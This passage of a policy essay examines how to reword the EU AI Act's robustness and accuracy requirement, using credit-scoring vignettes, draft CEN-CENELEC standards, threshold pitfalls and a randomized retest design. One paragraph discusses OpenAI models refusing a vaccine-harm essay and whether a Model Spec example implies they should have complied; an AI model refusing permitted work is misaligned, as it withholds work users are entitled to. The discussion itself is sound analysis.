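| Numeric limit | At least 75% of pairs ranked correctly | How much is enough | Can miss the purpose |
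| Named test method | Re-score applications after splitting debts | How to measure | Goes out of date |
| Worked examples | Two systems, one compliant and one not | Typical and borderline cases | Readers differ on what counts as similar |
| Official guidance | A Commission note on lending | Several of these, without amending the law | Engineers may not read it, or may treat it as law |
| Reader training | A workshop with practice cases | Misunderstandings among those who attend | Leaves the text unclear for everyone else |

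Definitions help only if engineers can use them. According to Tamponi and colleagues, a technical report on neural networks, adopted by the European standards bodies, describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". This wording is unambiguous, but no credit-scoring system could satisfy it. The report is also under copyright and not freely available, so many engineers will never read the definition.

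Worked examples can also be interpreted in more than one way. In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. When asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, OpenAI's models all refused. Zhang and colleagues think the tobacco example means they should have complied, but someone could reply that a false medical claim is different from a business plan. Pairs of examples that differ in one fact, like the credit-scorer vignettes, would show readers which fact matters.

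The evidence for increasing agreement is better for numbers and training. Printing probabilities beside the IPCC's words for likelihood brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Liao and colleagues trained a model to make its verdicts on the full set of rules match its verdicts on single rules, which cut the share of new conversations with conflicts from 71% to 38%. But they note that they could equally have trained it in the opposite direction. A workshop for engineers has the same limitation, since it teaches whatever interpretation the instructor holds.

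For Article 15, the best first repair is the one Tamponi and colleagues proposed in 2025. They would state the "robustness of what", meaning the aspect of performance that must stay stable, and the "robustness to what", meaning the disturbances it must withstand. For the credit scorer, a new clause could read:

> The system must continue to rank applicants reliably when their finances change over time, when applicants or brokers alter information they control, and when a data source fails.

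This would settle the three engineers' disagreement about what "robustness" covers, but not how reliable the ranking must be. The list would also have to differ by use. Tamponi and colleagues compare two systems that use the same broad type of neural network to look for disease in medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer system against deliberate attacks, and the tuberculosis system on American patients after training it on Chinese ones. Tamponi and colleagues therefore want general standards to supply the shared terms, domain-specific standards to list the disturbances, and a regularly updated repository to recommend tests.

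A single number is probably not possible. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds "cannot work" for accuracy because the right level depends on what the system replaces. A skin-cancer detector that takes over dermatologists' check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while one that only supports family doctors might be useful at a lower level of accuracy. The researchers would have providers document and justify their choice of metrics, test data and threshold. This gives an auditor something to examine, but two providers could still document opposite choices equally well. A standard for one use, such as personal loans, could set a minimum.

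### The technical standards for Article 15

The standard that could include these rewordings is still at an early stage. In January 2026, CEN and CENELEC were drafting prEN 18229-2, a standard on accuracy and robustness. Catalogue entries for that number now differ on its subject. The page from DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework*, keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness" but has an abstract about transparency, and it dates the draft January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* calls the same standard "Transparency".

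Two newer DIN projects probably explain this. Part 4 of the series, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, both began on 4 August 2026. The committee seems to have moved the two subjects into separate standards and given Part 2 to transparency, although the listings don't confirm it. Work on cybersecurity, the third requirement in Article 15, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on it, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went to the national members for comment in May.

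According to DIN, the original project on accuracy and robustness started in September 2025, but the two separate projects began only 16 months before Article 15 starts to apply to credit scoring. By then, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced exceptional steps to speed up the work. One advantage of the delay is that the committee can still test its wording before anyone relies on it. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as "not specific to any particular sector", so engineers will probably still have to choose their own thresholds for loans.

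### How a number can make things worse

Suppose the committee does set a limit, and requires the credit scorer to rank at least 75% of pairs correctly on the applications affected by any disturbance. All the engineers would then pass vignettes 1, 2, 5 and 7 and reject the other eight, so convergence would be perfect. But suppose the drafters also accept vignettes 9, 10 and 11, in which the model ranks only 72% of pairs correctly but staff decide the affected applications. The engineers would then match the drafters on 9 of 12 vignettes, or 75%. If they had matched on 80% under the old wording, the limit would have reduced their agreement with the drafters while increasing their agreement with each other.

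A limit on the overall error rate can also hide the problem it is meant to catch. If no more than 3% of all decisions may be wrong, and brokers have manipulated one application in 20, a lender that gets 1% of the ordinary applications wrong can get 41% of the manipulated ones wrong and still comply.

A provider could meet other limits by releasing a worse model. Suppose the share of correctly ranked pairs may fall by at most five percentage points during a disturbance. A model that falls from 80% to 74% fails, while one that falls from 70% to 66% passes, even though it ranks fewer pairs correctly both before and after the fall. xAI released a model that scored just under the company's own limit for lying, which suggests that companies pay attention to such margins.

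A better clause would set an absolute minimum for each listed disturbance, specify what happens when staff take over, and require the provider to report any other foreseeable disturbance. The word "foreseeable" is vague, but it would apply only to unlisted disturbances.

### The retest

A committee can find out whether a rewrite works by running an experiment:

1. Write fresh cases, and have the drafters judge them under the old wording before they see the new one.
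2. Recruit engineers who did not take part in the first study, and randomly assign each of them to the old or the new wording.
3. Give both groups the same cases and the same amount of time.
4. Compare convergence and fidelity between the groups, with separate figures for passes and rejections.
5. Apply a decision rule chosen in advance, for example to adopt the new wording only if fidelity rises and engineers do not pass more of the systems that the drafters reject.

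The drafters judge the cases before they read the new clause. Otherwise they might judge the cases by it, and the rewrite would score well even if it had changed the requirement. If the committee wants to change the requirement, it needs a new reference reading, and the experiment can no longer show which wording better expresses the old reading.

The cases must be new because the rewriter worked from the old ones, and a clause can fix those 12 vignettes without helping with others. Some should describe other uses, such as an exam grader. Others should look for flaws in the rewrite, for instance with a system that meets the limit but defeats its purpose, or one that misses the limit but that the drafters would accept. Without such cases, the 75% rule could seem to work better than it does.

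Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance in experience, employer and attitude to regulation. Each engineer should see only one version, because someone who has read both will notice what changed and guess what the researcher wants. If individual fidelity scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 100 engineers per group give an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of six points. With 50 per group, the improvement would have to be more than eight points to give the same chance of detection.

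| Convergence | Fidelity | What the committee should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Adopt the new wording, if it also passes the decision rule |
| Rises | Stays the same or falls | Reject it, because it teaches engineers a reading that the drafters don't share |
| Stays the same | Rises | Keep the change and look for the words that still divide readers |
| Falls | Rises | Check which engineers it helped and which it confused |
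| Stays the same or falls | Stays the same or falls | Keep the old wording and try a different repair |

The researcher should also give both wordings to the panel of models. If agreement improves on the same cases for the models and the engineers, the committee has some reason to use a panel to screen its next draft. If it improves only for the models, as could easily have happened with the rewritten rules about humanity, the rewriting has tailored the text to models instead of engineers.
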